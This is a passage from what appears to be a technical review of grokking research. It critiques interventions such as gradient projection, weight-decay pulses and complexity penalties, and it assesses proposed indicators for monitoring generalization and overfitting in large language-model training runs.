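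Partially projecting the gradient onto the learned directions (*s* = 0.75) delayed grokking by 600–800 steps, or 20–25%. With full projection (*s* = 1), which removes the rest of the gradient, none of 12 runs grokked. But full projection onto 16 random directions also prevented grokking, so that result is not specific to the learned directions. Xu acknowledges that 16 directions are too few for a network with 290,000 parameters.

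Full projection would also leave the embeddings, the feed-forward layers and the output layer with no gradient, because all 16 learned directions lie in the attention matrices. Unless Xu also turned off weight decay, those weights would have kept shrinking toward zero. A network trained this way could fail to generalize for many reasons unrelated to the defect.

The random control for the partial projections hardly disturbs training, so its small effect on the grokking time (less than 50 steps) is only weak evidence that the projections are more specific. On average, 16 random directions out of 290,000 contain about 0.006% of the gradient's squared length. At *s* = 0.75, the control therefore multiplies nearly the whole gradient by 0.25, and AdamW largely cancels this because it divides each weight's gradient by its recent size. Projection onto the learned directions also changes the gradient's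 direction, which AdamW can't undo in the same way. A better control would use directions that contain as much of the gradient as the learned ones but come from elsewhere, such as a run that memorized without generalizing.

These runs kept the learned directions and removed the others, so if anything they show that the other directions are needed. Xu interprets the results as evidence that grokking requires movement along the learned directions, but testing that would require removing those directions and keeping the rest. Neither experiment directly sets the defect, which depends on how the loss surface curves around the current weights.

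#### Kicks on modular arithmetic

Xu also tried to raise the defect by pushing the weights along the commutator direction, which is the difference between the end points of two gradient steps taken in opposite orders. The pushes ranged from 50 to 500 times the length of a gradient step, and Xu recomputed their direction every 50 steps. As a control, Xu applied pushes of the same size in random directions.

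This design is better because it has several doses and a matched control. All 27 runs grokked at about step 3,200, with no clear difference from ordinary training, so kicks along the commutator direction weren't enough to speed up grokking at these sizes. The experiment is weaker evidence about the defect, because the loss surface isn't necessarily more curved at the point where a kick moves the weights. The kicks may also have been too weak to matter. A kick large enough to change the grokking time in either direction would have been a useful positive control.

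#### The speed-up on SCAN and Dyck

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* reports that amplifying the defect does speed up grokking on other tasks, by about 32% on SCAN and 50% on Dyck. The experiments used either a single kick along the commutator direction or repeated noise at right angles to the gradient. The paper also describes attempts to suppress the defect by projecting the gradient onto the learned directions or penalizing its component outside them. The last row below shows results from ordinary runs at the same learning rates, reported elsewhere in the paper.

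| Condition | Grokking time on SCAN | Grokking time on Dyck |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 9,500–17,500 | About 2,900 |
| One kick | Did not grok | About 1,500 |
| Repeated noise | About 8,500 | About 40% earlier |
| Projection | About 28,500 | About 4,500 |
| Penalty | Did not grok | Delayed |
| Ordinary runs reported elsewhere | 6,500–7,200 | 2,900–7,500 |

The evidence for a speed-up on SCAN is weak. The paper reports a 32% speed-up over the fastest run without an intervention, but that run took 9,500 steps and the run with noise took 8,500, which is only 11% fewer. A 32% speed-up would need a baseline of about 12,500 steps. More importantly, all three ordinary runs in the last row grokked sooner than the run with noise, so whatever caused the difference between the two sets of ordinary runs had a larger effect than the intervention.

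On Dyck, 2,900 steps matches the fastest of the three ordinary seeds. The others took 4,400 and 7,500, so the run slowed by projection falls within the range of the ordinary seeds. The run with the kick is more convincing because it grokked earlier than all three, but it needs repeating with several seeds.

Even if the speed-up on Dyck is real, it may not be specific to the defect. The paper does not describe a control with random kicks of the same size, but the repeated noise is close to one, because almost any random direction in a network with 150,000 parameters is nearly at right angles to the gradient. This noise brought grokking forward by 40%, almost as much as the kick along the commutator direction. Perhaps disturbing the weights generally helps when a network trains on only 50 strings.

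The paper explains the differences between tasks by proposing that some general solutions are easier to reach than others. For SCAN, it suggests that the kick was too disruptive for a network with separate parts for reading commands and producing actions. This is plausible, but it would mean that a kick can have a large effect for reasons other than the defect.

### Changing weight decay after synchronization

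Sivasankar originally claimed causal evidence that synchronization among a network's units leads to grokking. The experiment started from a network trained on addition modulo 97 and saved at step 1,000, when its synchronization score was 0.84. Sivasankar trained six copies with different amounts of weight decay. The original paper describes 0.84 as the score's ceiling, but the score later rose to about 0.97.

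| Weight decay after step 1,000 | Further steps before grokking |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 1,500 |
| 3 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 1,000, then training became unstable |
| 5 | 1,000, then training became unstable |
| 10 | Training became unstable without grokking |

This experiment varies the strength of weight decay across copies of a network that start from the same weights. It is good evidence that stronger weight decay makes grokking happen earlier in this network, up to a point. But the experiment never manipulated synchronization, the measure itself, and the revised paper withdraws the causal claim for this reason.

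The results show that a synchronization score alone can't forecast the grokking time. The same score of 0.84 preceded grokking by 3,000 steps in one copy and 1,000 in another. A forecaster would also have to know the weight decay.

Sivasankar originally fitted the delay as 3,000 divided by the weight decay. That formula fits the first three rows exactly, but checkpoints were 500 steps apart. A recorded delay of 3,000 steps could be anything between 2,500 and 3,000, and one of 1,000 could be anything between 500 and 1,000. Tripling the weight decay may therefore have shortened the delay by a factor of 2.5 to 6.

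To test whether synchronization itself contributes to grokking, a researcher could keep weight decay at 1 and add a small penalty when many units share the same frequency. A control group of networks would get a penalty that changes the units' activations just as much without affecting how many share a frequency. If only the first penalty delayed grokking, and strengthening it delayed grokking further, the evidence that synchronization plays a causal role would be much stronger.

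### Weight-decay pulses

A change to weight decay may have different effects at different points in the plateau. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) raised or lowered weight decay for 500 epochs, then restored it and recorded how much earlier or later the network generalized. They copied the full training state before each change, including the optimizer's running averages and the state of the random number generator, so each altered run differed from the ordinary run only in its weight decay.

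The experiment covered ten pulse sizes at many starting points in 70 runs, for a total of 239,260 pulsed copies. The main task was to decide whether two numbers from 0 to 47 have the same parity. Repeat experiments used sparse parity and addition modulo 67.

In the main example, the network memorized its training data by epoch 375 and reached 95% test accuracy at about epoch 9,625. Pulses of weight decay before about epoch 5,000 changed the grokking time inconsistently, and a larger increase could have a smaller effect than a modest one, or the opposite effect. From about epoch 5,000–5,500 onward, larger increases brought generalization forward by more and larger decreases delayed it by more, even though test accuracy was still at chance. The other tasks showed the same change from inconsistent to ordered responses, at different times.

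If small changes to weight decay can shift the grokking time unpredictably, as these results suggest, a single run that groks earlier after an intervention doesn't show much about what the intervention changed. Testing several doses and several seeds is especially important early in the plateau. Xu's interventions on modular arithmetic, for example, began at step 500, soon after memorization.

#### Timing and choice of solution

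Lin and Wang also checked whether the pulses changed which solution a network reached. They took the pulsed and ordinary networks when each first reached the same test accuracy and measured how far test loss rose along the straight line between their weights. A large rise, or barrier, means that poor solutions lie between the two networks. The barriers shrank toward zero as the pulses came later, but the orderly effects on timing continued. Late pulses therefore mostly changed when a network generalized, while early ones could also change which solution it reached.

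On the main task, the ordinary network's weight norm stayed within about 4% of its value at memorization for most of the plateau, so a gradual fall in the norm can't explain why the responses became orderly. But the pulses may act through the norm. With a learning rate of 0.001, raising weight decay by 1 for 500 epochs would shrink the weights by 39% if the training loss did not counteract the decay. Clamping the norm during and after each pulse would test whether the pulses act this way. If AdamW's weight decay matters only because it changes the norm, as the clamp experiments suggest, the pulses should have almost no effect with the norm clamped.

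Lin and Wang found a similar pattern when they briefly changed an L1 penalty instead of weight decay. Increasing the penalty well before the transition sped up generalization, but the size of the effect followed the dose only when the change was made close to the transition.

Selection limits how widely these findings apply. On the main task, 177 of 1,000 ordinary runs reached 95% test accuracy by the end of training. Of these, 105 had a long plateau followed by a sharp rise, and the study used the first 30. On sparse parity, 24 of 508 runs qualified. On the addition task, the study used all 16 runs and still found the change to orderly responses, so selection alone doesn't explain it.

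The onset of orderly responses can't currently give advance warning, because researchers have to train each pulsed copy until it groks to find out how the pulse changed its grokking time. The main example alone required 3,310 copies. A measure that changed at the same point and was available immediately could show when adjusting weight decay would have a predictable effect.

### Rewarding a particular structure

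Howe's experiments with an extra loss term come closer to meeting all the requirements. With weight decay unchanged, most networks generalized when the term drew together examples with the same answer. None generalized without the term, even though their norms followed the same course. The term must therefore have helped in some way that didn't depend on the norm.

Howe's control with randomly grouped examples shows that the grouping matters, but drawing together examples with different answers may itself prevent a network from learning the rule. The comparison with matched norms is therefore better evidence that the correct grouping helps.

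Even that comparison doesn't show that adding the term is useful overall. The term helped a network generalize despite a high norm, but the term had also caused that high norm, and ordinary networks generalized without the term at their usual lower norms.

DeMoss and colleagues added a penalty on a complexity measure in their 2024 study. As Truong and colleagues describe it, the penalty uses the spectral entropy of the weight matrices,

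H = −Σᵢ *q*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ,

where *q*ᵢ is a singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. This differs from the entropy in the mixing experiment, which describes activations. Lowering H concentrates each weight matrix in fewer directions. Networks trained with the penalty grokked, and DeMoss and colleagues could compress them by a factor of 30–40.

The penalty changes a measure more directly than mixing does, but its success doesn't show that H itself causes generalization. Notsawo and colleagues also produced grokking with L1 and nuclear-norm penalties, so penalizing other properties can also bring about generalization. H also differs from description length, the complexity measure that DeMoss and colleagues tracked during training.

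One advantage of H for experiments is that doubling all the weights doesn't change it, since each singular value and their sum both double. Researchers could therefore hold the weight norm fixed and vary only the strength of a penalty that lowers H. They could compare this with a second penalty that changes the gradients equally but doesn't lower H. If grokking came earlier as H fell, and only under the first penalty, H would pass a much stricter test than it has so far.

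### When can a measure stand in for grokking?

Medical researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for an outcome that takes longer to observe. A trial might measure blood pressure instead of waiting to see who has a stroke. In 1989, the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion for surrogates. The treatment must affect both the surrogate and the outcome, the surrogate must help predict the outcome, and once we know the surrogate, also knowing the treatment must not improve the prediction.

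In a grokking experiment, weight decay could be the treatment, the onset of a complexity measure the surrogate, and the grokking time the outcome. If the measure meets the criterion, runs with the same onset should have the same distribution of grokking times whatever their weight decay.

An event can precede grokking in every run without predicting when a run will grok. In Sivasankar's revised study, memorization preceded grokking in all 179 runs that grokked. But every run on a given task memorized at the same checkpoint, so memorization time could not distinguish runs that grokked early from those that grokked late.

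A measure can fail the criterion even when its onset helps predict grokking. The invented example below has eight runs, four at each of two weight decay values. The last two columns show grokking times for a measure that fails the criterion and for one that meets it.

| Weight decay | Onset | Number of runs | Grokking time if the measure fails | Grokking time if the measure passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
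| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 3 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 3 | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1 | 6,000 | 12,000 |

The onset of the failing measure doesn't capture most of weight decay's effect on grokking time. Among runs with an onset at step 1,000, doubling the weight decay still reduces the grokking time from 10,000 steps to 5,000. The measure nevertheless looks good by the usual standards. It leads grokking by at least 4,000 steps in every run. Stronger weight decay usually makes the onset earlier, and runs with an early onset grok at step 6,250 on average, compared with step 10,500 for the others.

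In this example, doubling the weight decay reduces the average grokking time from 11,500 steps to 5,250, a reduction of 6,250. If weight decay changed only how many runs had an early onset, and the grokking time for each onset stayed what it was at a weight decay of 1, the average would fall only to 10,500, a reduction of 1,000. The remaining 5,250 steps of the reduction come from an effect of weight decay that the onset doesn't reflect.

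With the passing measure, the grokking time depends only on the onset, so weight decay doesn't help predict it once the onset is known. Doubling the weight decay still makes grokking happen 3,000 steps earlier on average, but only because more runs have an early onset.

Real experiments would need many runs to establish this. With only four runs at each weight decay, a study could easily miss a remaining effect of weight decay and wrongly conclude that the measure accounted for the whole effect. Passing the criterion would not prove that the measure causes grokking either, because the measure might only track the cause. Sivasankar's copied networks come close to failing the criterion, since they had the same synchronization score but different grokking times. However, their weight decay differed only after the score was recorded, so a fair test would use a later score.

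The criterion also applies to each treatment separately. Under AdamW, weight decay seems to affect the grokking time almost entirely through the weight norm, so the norm's full trajectory might come close to meeting the criterion for weight decay. The norm at grokking does not meet it for the learning rate, because changing the learning rate in ordinary networks changed the grokking time considerably but left that norm almost the same.

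## Monitoring larger training runs

Most of the networks discussed so far are small enough for a researcher to train dozens of copies and see which ones generalize. A lab training a large language model usually has a single run that it can't afford to repeat. An indicator developed on modular arithmetic would have to work under these very different conditions.

### How pretraining differs

In modular arithmetic, a network sees each training example thousands of times, so its training loss can fall almost to zero while its test loss stays high. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), usually uses each document about once. The loss on a new batch, computed before the weights change, is therefore a loss on unseen text, so there is no separate memorization time to compare with a grokking time.

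A language model learns many skills at different times, so generalization doesn't happen at a single point in training. A measure of the whole network might change because the model is learning arithmetic when the lab wants to know about code. The learning rate follows a schedule, and labs often change the data mixture partway through, so a measure may also shift for reasons unrelated to generalization. These causes are hard to tell apart with only one run. Comparing skills within that run could partly replace comparing seeds, since a good indicator should change earlier for skills the model learns earlier. But fifty skills provide less evidence than fifty runs because they all share one schedule.

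The 2025 position paper *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* argues that there is little evidence that grokking occurs in real applications. If so, an indicator of grokking may have nothing to detect in an ordinary pretraining run. The paper still considers such phenomena potentially useful for testing general theories of deep learning.

Song and Ye's work on model size suggests why a delay might be rare. They measured how long small transformers took to generalize on modular division, and how long the same networks took to fit an equally large table of random answers, which can only be memorized. The smaller networks generalized faster than they could memorize, and they showed no delay. Larger networks memorized faster. A delay appeared in every seed only once the networks reached roughly the size at which memorizing became faster than generalizing.

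Having enough capacity to memorize the training data was not sufficient to delay generalization. Song and Ye estimate that their networks can store about 0.785 bits per parameter. The training answers for division modulo 97 amount to about 31,000 bits, which should fit in about 39,000 parameters, but networks larger than that still generalized immediately. Across ten primes, the network size at which the two times crossed almost perfectly predicted the order of the sizes at which delays began, but it overestimated those sizes by about 48%, and the error changed with the training settings.

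By this reasoning, a delay is unlikely in most pretraining. At 0.785 bits per parameter, a model with 3 billion parameters could store about 2.4 billion bits. A dataset of 100 billion tokens contains about a hundred times as much, even counting only the 2.5 bits per token that a model with a loss of 1.75 fails to predict. The estimate of 0.785 comes from tiny networks and could be several times too low for language models, but the data would still far exceed the model's capacity. Delays seem more likely when a model trains repeatedly on a small dataset, as in some fine-tuning.

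### Delayed generalization in OLMoE

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) report that grokking occurs in pretraining, but at different times for different groups of data. They studied ten public checkpoints, from step 5,000 to step 1,100,000, of OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts language model with 7 billion parameters. Each layer of the model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

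They took 10,000 passages of training data from each of four areas: math, code, commonsense and organic chemistry. A passage counts as memorized from the first checkpoint after which its loss stays below a threshold and within 0.05 of its final value. A benchmark question counts as generalized from the first checkpoint after which the model answers it correctly with at most one later error. Before testing each checkpoint, they briefly fine-tuned it to follow instructions.

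Li and colleagues then grouped the passages and questions by these dates and paired each group of passages with a group of questions on similar content. They show four pairs from math:

| Passages memorized at step | Questions generalized at step | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 125,000 | 120,000 |
| 125,000 | 490,000 | 365,000 |
| 245,000 | 615,000 | 370,000 |
| 370,000 | 855,000 | 485,000 |

Li and colleagues use "memorized" in an unusual sense, to mean that the model's loss on a passage is below a threshold. For chemistry, they tested thresholds from 1.5 to 2.0, which correspond to a typical probability of only 14–22% for the correct token. At step 5,000, the model had completed less than 0.5% of the steps it would take by the last checkpoint, so it had probably not yet seen most of the passages it had "memorized." Li and colleagues acknowledge that low loss on unseen passages comes from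 combining what the model has already learned, and that earlier studies might have called this generalization.

The pairing of passages with questions is also a problem. Suppose that both had groups at each of the first nine checkpoints, and that each group of passages was paired with a different group of questions. The delays would then add up to zero, because both sides would use the same nine checkpoints. The four delays in the table add up to 1,340,000 steps, so in the other five pairs the questions would have generalized an average of 268,000 steps before the passages were memorized. Some checkpoints may have had no group, in which case the sum could differ. Either way, the analysis concentrates on passages memorized early, which have the most room for a positive delay. Comparing the delays with those from random pairings would show whether matching by content matters.

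#### Measuring the routes through the experts

Li and colleagues propose two measures of how the model routes its training data. One, pathway distance, compares the experts that two passages use. For each layer, Li and colleagues average the router's weights over a passage's tokens and list the experts from highest weight to lowest until the list covers 70% of the total. They join the lists from all layers into one string per passage, then count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one passage's string into the other's.

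Early in training, most passages take almost the same route. The routes then diverge. Later, the routes of passages that already count as memorized become more similar, especially in the early layers, but they grow further apart in the last layer.

Pathway consistency measures how similarly neighboring layers route a single passage of text. Each layer's router has a vector for every expert. The measure averages these vectors, weighted by how much the passage uses each expert, and compares the averages between neighboring layers. The published formula subtracts their similarity from 1, so a higher value should mean less consistent routing, and the accompanying text confirms this. The results, however, treat a rise as greater consistency. Either the formula or the interpretation has the wrong sign, so it is unclear whether routing became smoother or more erratic as the model improved.

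#### What the correlations show

Across the four areas, benchmark accuracy has a correlation of −0.93 to −0.98 with pathway distance and 0.92 to 0.99 with pathway consistency. Training and validation loss are much worse indicators of accuracy, and their correlations with it change sign between areas.

These correlations appear to come from only four to six checkpoints each. The analysis keeps only checkpoints after accuracy in an area has begun its sustained rise. The rank correlations are 0.9487 in math and chemistry, 0.9747 in commonsense and 0.9856 in code, which are the values that four, five and six points respectively give when the two rankings agree except for one tie. With four points, the math correlation of −0.95 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1 to 0.16.

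Steady drift alone could also produce correlations this strong. In chemistry, training loss has the same rank correlation as consistency, 0.9487, although a measure of improvement should have the opposite sign. The comparison leaves out the step number, which might have done as well as the pathway measures.

The study therefore shows a correlation within one run, with no evidence that the measures change before accuracy does. It excludes the checkpoints before accuracy starts to rise, when a warning would be most useful. Nobody could have computed the measures in this form during training, because deciding which passages count as memorized requires their loss at the final checkpoint.

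In a later version of *Grokking in Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2026) add several checks. The distance between math passages and code passages fluctuates without a clear trend, so the fall within each area doesn't seem to come from a change affecting all data equally. They also test whether the distance simply reflects how evenly the router uses the experts, and find a correlation of only 0.24 over 141,530 pairs of passages. The low correlation doesn't rule this out, because the average distance changes by only about 5% during training, and a factor that explains little of the variation between pairs could still cause a change that small.

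They also trained nanoMoE, a model with 55 million parameters, and again found that distance fell and consistency rose after memorization. According to the paper, they evaluated ten checkpoints, but all sixteen rank correlations in its table are multiples of 0.1, as they would be with five checkpoints. A second model makes the trend more credible but doesn't show that the trend could have predicted generalization.

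### A sign of overfitting in pretraining

Shehper and Vaswani (2026), in *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio*, look for signs that a language model is starting to overfit. Their measure compares the unembedding matrix *W* with the network's final activations *X*. For activations with *n* dimensions, the log-alignment ratio (LAR) is

LAR = logₙ [ ‖WX‖ / (‖W‖ ‖X‖) ],

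where ‖·‖ is the root-mean-square size of a matrix's entries. The ratio is high when the matrix and the activations concentrate on the same few directions. If both spread evenly over the same *k* directions, it equals 1 − ½ logₙ *k*. With *n* = 4,096, this gives 1 for one direction and 0.75 for 64. At initialization, it is about 0.5.

In small transformers trained on 12 arithmetic and permutation tasks, LAR rose during training whether or not the network grokked. It ended above 0.65 in the networks that grokked and at or below 0.65 in the others. A monitor that relied on the rise alone would therefore give false alarms, and the final level is known too late to forecast grokking.

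The pretraining experiments are more relevant to large runs. Shehper and Vaswani trained ten 3-billion-parameter models on about 2 billion tokens each. They varied the dataset size, so models with less data repeated it more often. They used two optimizers, Adam and Muon. After an early peak, LAR fell slowly in healthy runs and faster in those that overfitted. The table gives the steepest fall in LAR in any 1,000-step window, including windows after overfitting began.

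| Dataset (tokens) | Passes over the data | Adam: steepest fall | Adam overfits? | Muon: steepest fall | Muon overfits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 0.02 | 0.0022 | No | 0.0036 | No |
| 1.6 billion | 1.4 | 0.0022 | No | 0.0050 | No |
| 800 million | 2.7 | 0.0026 | No | 0.0061 | Yes |
| 400 million | 5.5 | 0.0059 | Yes | 0.0141 | Yes |
| 200 million | 11 | 0.0116 | Yes | 0.0258 | Yes |

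An alarm set at 0.0023 would catch both Adam runs that overfitted. It would also go off in the Adam run with 800 million tokens, which may have been about to overfit when training stopped. But it would raise false alarms in both healthy Muon runs. The number of passes over the data also separates most of these runs correctly, and a lab knows that number before training starts. A harder test would be to keep the number of passes fixed and check whether LAR distinguishes the models that overfit from those that don't.

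Shehper and Vaswani also plot how far LAR falls below its value in the 100-billion-token run, and this difference closely follows the gap between validation and training loss. But to calculate the difference, a lab would need a baseline from a comparable run that didn't overfit. Shehper and Vaswani describe their evidence as correlational and have not tested whether changing LAR prevents overfitting.

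Replacing the usual learning-rate decay with a constant rate had no noticeable effect on LAR, so the slowdown in healthy runs is probably not just a result of smaller learning rates. But the constant rate also gave a worse final loss, 1.80 instead of 1.75, which LAR did not reflect. Absolute thresholds are unlikely to transfer between designs, since the peak fell from about 0.68 to 0.56 when the models used the same matrix for input embedding and unembedding.

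### Attention heads at different model sizes

An attention head sets how much each position in the input draws on the others. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, tracks the average cosine similarity between the attention patterns of different heads in the same layer. A second measure is how much the heads differ in entropy, which is high for a head that spreads its attention widely. Both are computed from attention weights alone, without labels.

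The experiments used modular arithmetic and models with 0.82 million, 19 million and 85 million parameters. In the smallest model, the similarity between heads rose from 0.93 to 0.995 around the time of grokking, then fell to about 0.88 as the heads became more specialized. With the same weight decay of 1, the 85-million-parameter model failed to generalize, and its heads were identical (similarity 1.000) by epoch 3,000.

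A similarity above 0.99 would therefore have appeared both when the small model succeeded and when the large one failed. The large model may have failed because a weight decay of 1 was too strong for it, as the small model also failed at a weight decay of 10. Even so, a user who applied the small model's settings and similarity threshold to the large model would have misread the run.

Verma also tested whether measurements at epoch 1,000 could predict a run's long-term outcome: lasting generalization, no generalization, or generalization followed by collapse. Verma trained the forecasting model on 998 runs and tested it on 50 new ones with weight decays absent from the training data. Its AUROC was 0.80, below Verma's preset target of 0.85, so Verma describes the measures as "correlational only."

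Setting a target in advance and reporting the failure is good practice, but even 0.80 may overstate what attention adds. The model also used weight decay, the weight norm and test accuracy as inputs, and it relied most on the first two. Many of the networks could already have grokked by epoch 1,000, since those with a weight decay of 0.1 or more took about 83 to 1,090 epochs to do so. It would be fairer to compare the result with that of the same model without the attention measures.

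### Generalization that does not last

Prakash and Martin found that a network can grok and then lose its ability to generalize much later, while its training accuracy stays high. In their experiments, the weight norm and the sparsity of activations did not reveal this collapse. They detected it with the heavy-tail exponent, which describes how quickly large values become rare in a weight matrix's spectrum.

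Verma found similar collapses in 4 of 20 transformers trained for 20,000 epochs. None of the five networks with a weight decay of 0.1 collapsed, but two of the five with a weight decay of 1 did. In one network that Verma followed in detail, test accuracy fell to 46%. Its heavy-tail exponent had dropped from 2.07 to 1.39 by epoch 500, when the network was starting to grok, and stayed at about 1.5 or below until the end, with no distinct sign of the later collapse.

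The attention heads did change during the collapse. Their similarity rose to 0.99, but it had also exceeded 0.99 during grokking, so the value alone doesn't show whether the network is gaining or losing the ability to generalize. The number of independent directions in which the heads' patterns vary, scaled from 0 to 1, reached its lowest value during the collapse, falling from 0.86 at initialization to 0.71 at grokking and 0.13 at the end. But it had already moved between 0.18 and 0.55 while the network was generalizing, so some healthy values were close to the value at collapse.

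A monitor that stops at the first sign of generalization would miss these failures. Held-out accuracy would show them directly, so an internal measure would be useful only if it detected the collapse earlier or worked without labeled held-out data.

### What a usable alarm would need

An indicator for large runs would have to improve on held-out loss, which takes little computation to measure in pretraining. Shehper and Vaswani use 2.6 million held-out tokens per evaluation, about 13 times as many as in a training batch. A forward pass takes roughly a third of the computation of a full training step, so one evaluation takes about as much as 4.4 steps. Evaluating every 1,000 steps adds about 0.4% to the total training computation.

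Loss on general text may miss changes in a particular skill. In that case, the right baseline is the model's loss on correct answers to questions that test the skill. The OLMoE study instead uses validation data from separate datasets, and in its plotted example, validation loss varies only between about 2.695 and 2.700. Outperforming that baseline is weak evidence that a pathway measure adds information.

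Labs should set the alarm rule on small models, then test it unchanged on larger ones. For example, a lab could choose the measure, threshold and number of repeated signals on models with 1 million parameters, then apply the same rule to models with 20 million and 100 million. If every size needs a new threshold, the lab won't know which one to use for its largest run until that run is over. The rule could adjust for model size, but that adjustment would also have to be fixed in advance.

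#### False alarms from repeated checks

A monitor that checks a run many times has many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose a lab checks a run of one million steps every 1,000 steps, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm. If the 1,000 checks were independent, the chance of no false alarms during the run would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

| False-alarm chance per check | Independent checks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
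|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1% |
| 1% | 50 | 39% |
| 1% | 1,000 | More than 99.99% |
| 0.005% | 1,000 | 5% |

Successive checks of the same network usually give similar results, so 1,000 checks might be equivalent to only 50 independent ones. That would still leave a 39% chance of a false alarm. Requiring two alarms in a row helps if the noise changes between checks, but it does little if the measure stays high for thousands of steps.

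A lab may also watch several measures at once. With 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole run, the chance of at least one is 64%. Labs should therefore estimate the false-alarm rate for the full set of measures over a whole run. One way is to record the most extreme value in each of many healthy runs and set the threshold from those values. A threshold set from short runs may still be too low for a longer one, which has more time to produce an unusual value.

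#### Changes that leave the model the same

An indicator shouldn't change when the network's behavior stays the same, but the weight norm can do so in networks with LayerNorm, and so can pathway distance. Pathway distance compares strings that contain the experts' numbers. If it counts character edits, replacing expert 3 with expert 5 takes one edit and replacing it with expert 47 takes two. The numbers are arbitrary labels, so renumbering the experts would change the distance without changing the model.

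LAR does better, since doubling all of *W* or all of *X* leaves it unchanged. But it can change if different dimensions are rescaled by different amounts. Suppose *W* is (1, 1) and every activation vector is (1, 1), so the output is 2 and LAR is 1. Doubling the first activation and halving its weight keeps the output at 2 but lowers LAR to about 0.68. A normalization layer with learnable scales just before the unembedding would allow such rescaling during training.

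#### Cost and time to act

Measuring the commutator defect takes a lot of compute. Each pair of batches requires four gradient computations, and Xu used nine pairs on modular arithmetic, so each measurement required 36 gradient computations. If each batch were as large as a training batch, measuring the defect every 1,000 steps would add about 3.6% to the compute used for training, and every 100 steps would add 36%. Truong and colleagues claim an overhead of less than 1% for spectral entropy.

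Overhead in small models can be a poor guide to overhead in large ones. Verma's attention measures added about 3% to training time, but the inputs were only three tokens long, so each head had nine attention weights per example. With 8,192-token inputs, each head would have about 67 million. Software for training large models often avoids storing all of these weights, so a monitor might have to recompute them for a small sample.

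The warning also has to come early enough to be useful. If a run completes 10,000 steps a day and a lab needs three days to test a model for a new ability, the warning must come at least 30,000 steps before the ability appears, plus the time needed to confirm the alarm. The OLMoE checkpoints are about 120,000 steps apart, too far to detect a lead of that length. A lab that could pause training would need less warning, but it would have to weigh the delay caused by each false alarm.

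#### Training on the indicator

An indicator may stop working once developers train a model to score well on it. Pathway distance could fall to zero if the router sent every passage to the same experts, whether or not the model had learned anything useful. Early in OLMoE's training, passages took nearly identical routes while the model was still poor at the benchmarks.

This is a practical concern because developers may have good reasons to optimize such measures. Li and colleagues cite work on other mixture-of-experts models in which encouraging related inputs to take similar routes improved generalization. Even if this training helps, the old relationship between distance and accuracy may no longer hold, so developers would need to remeasure the false-alarm rate and lead time on models trained that way. The same applies if they repeatedly choose data or settings to improve the indicator,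 even without adding it to the training loss.
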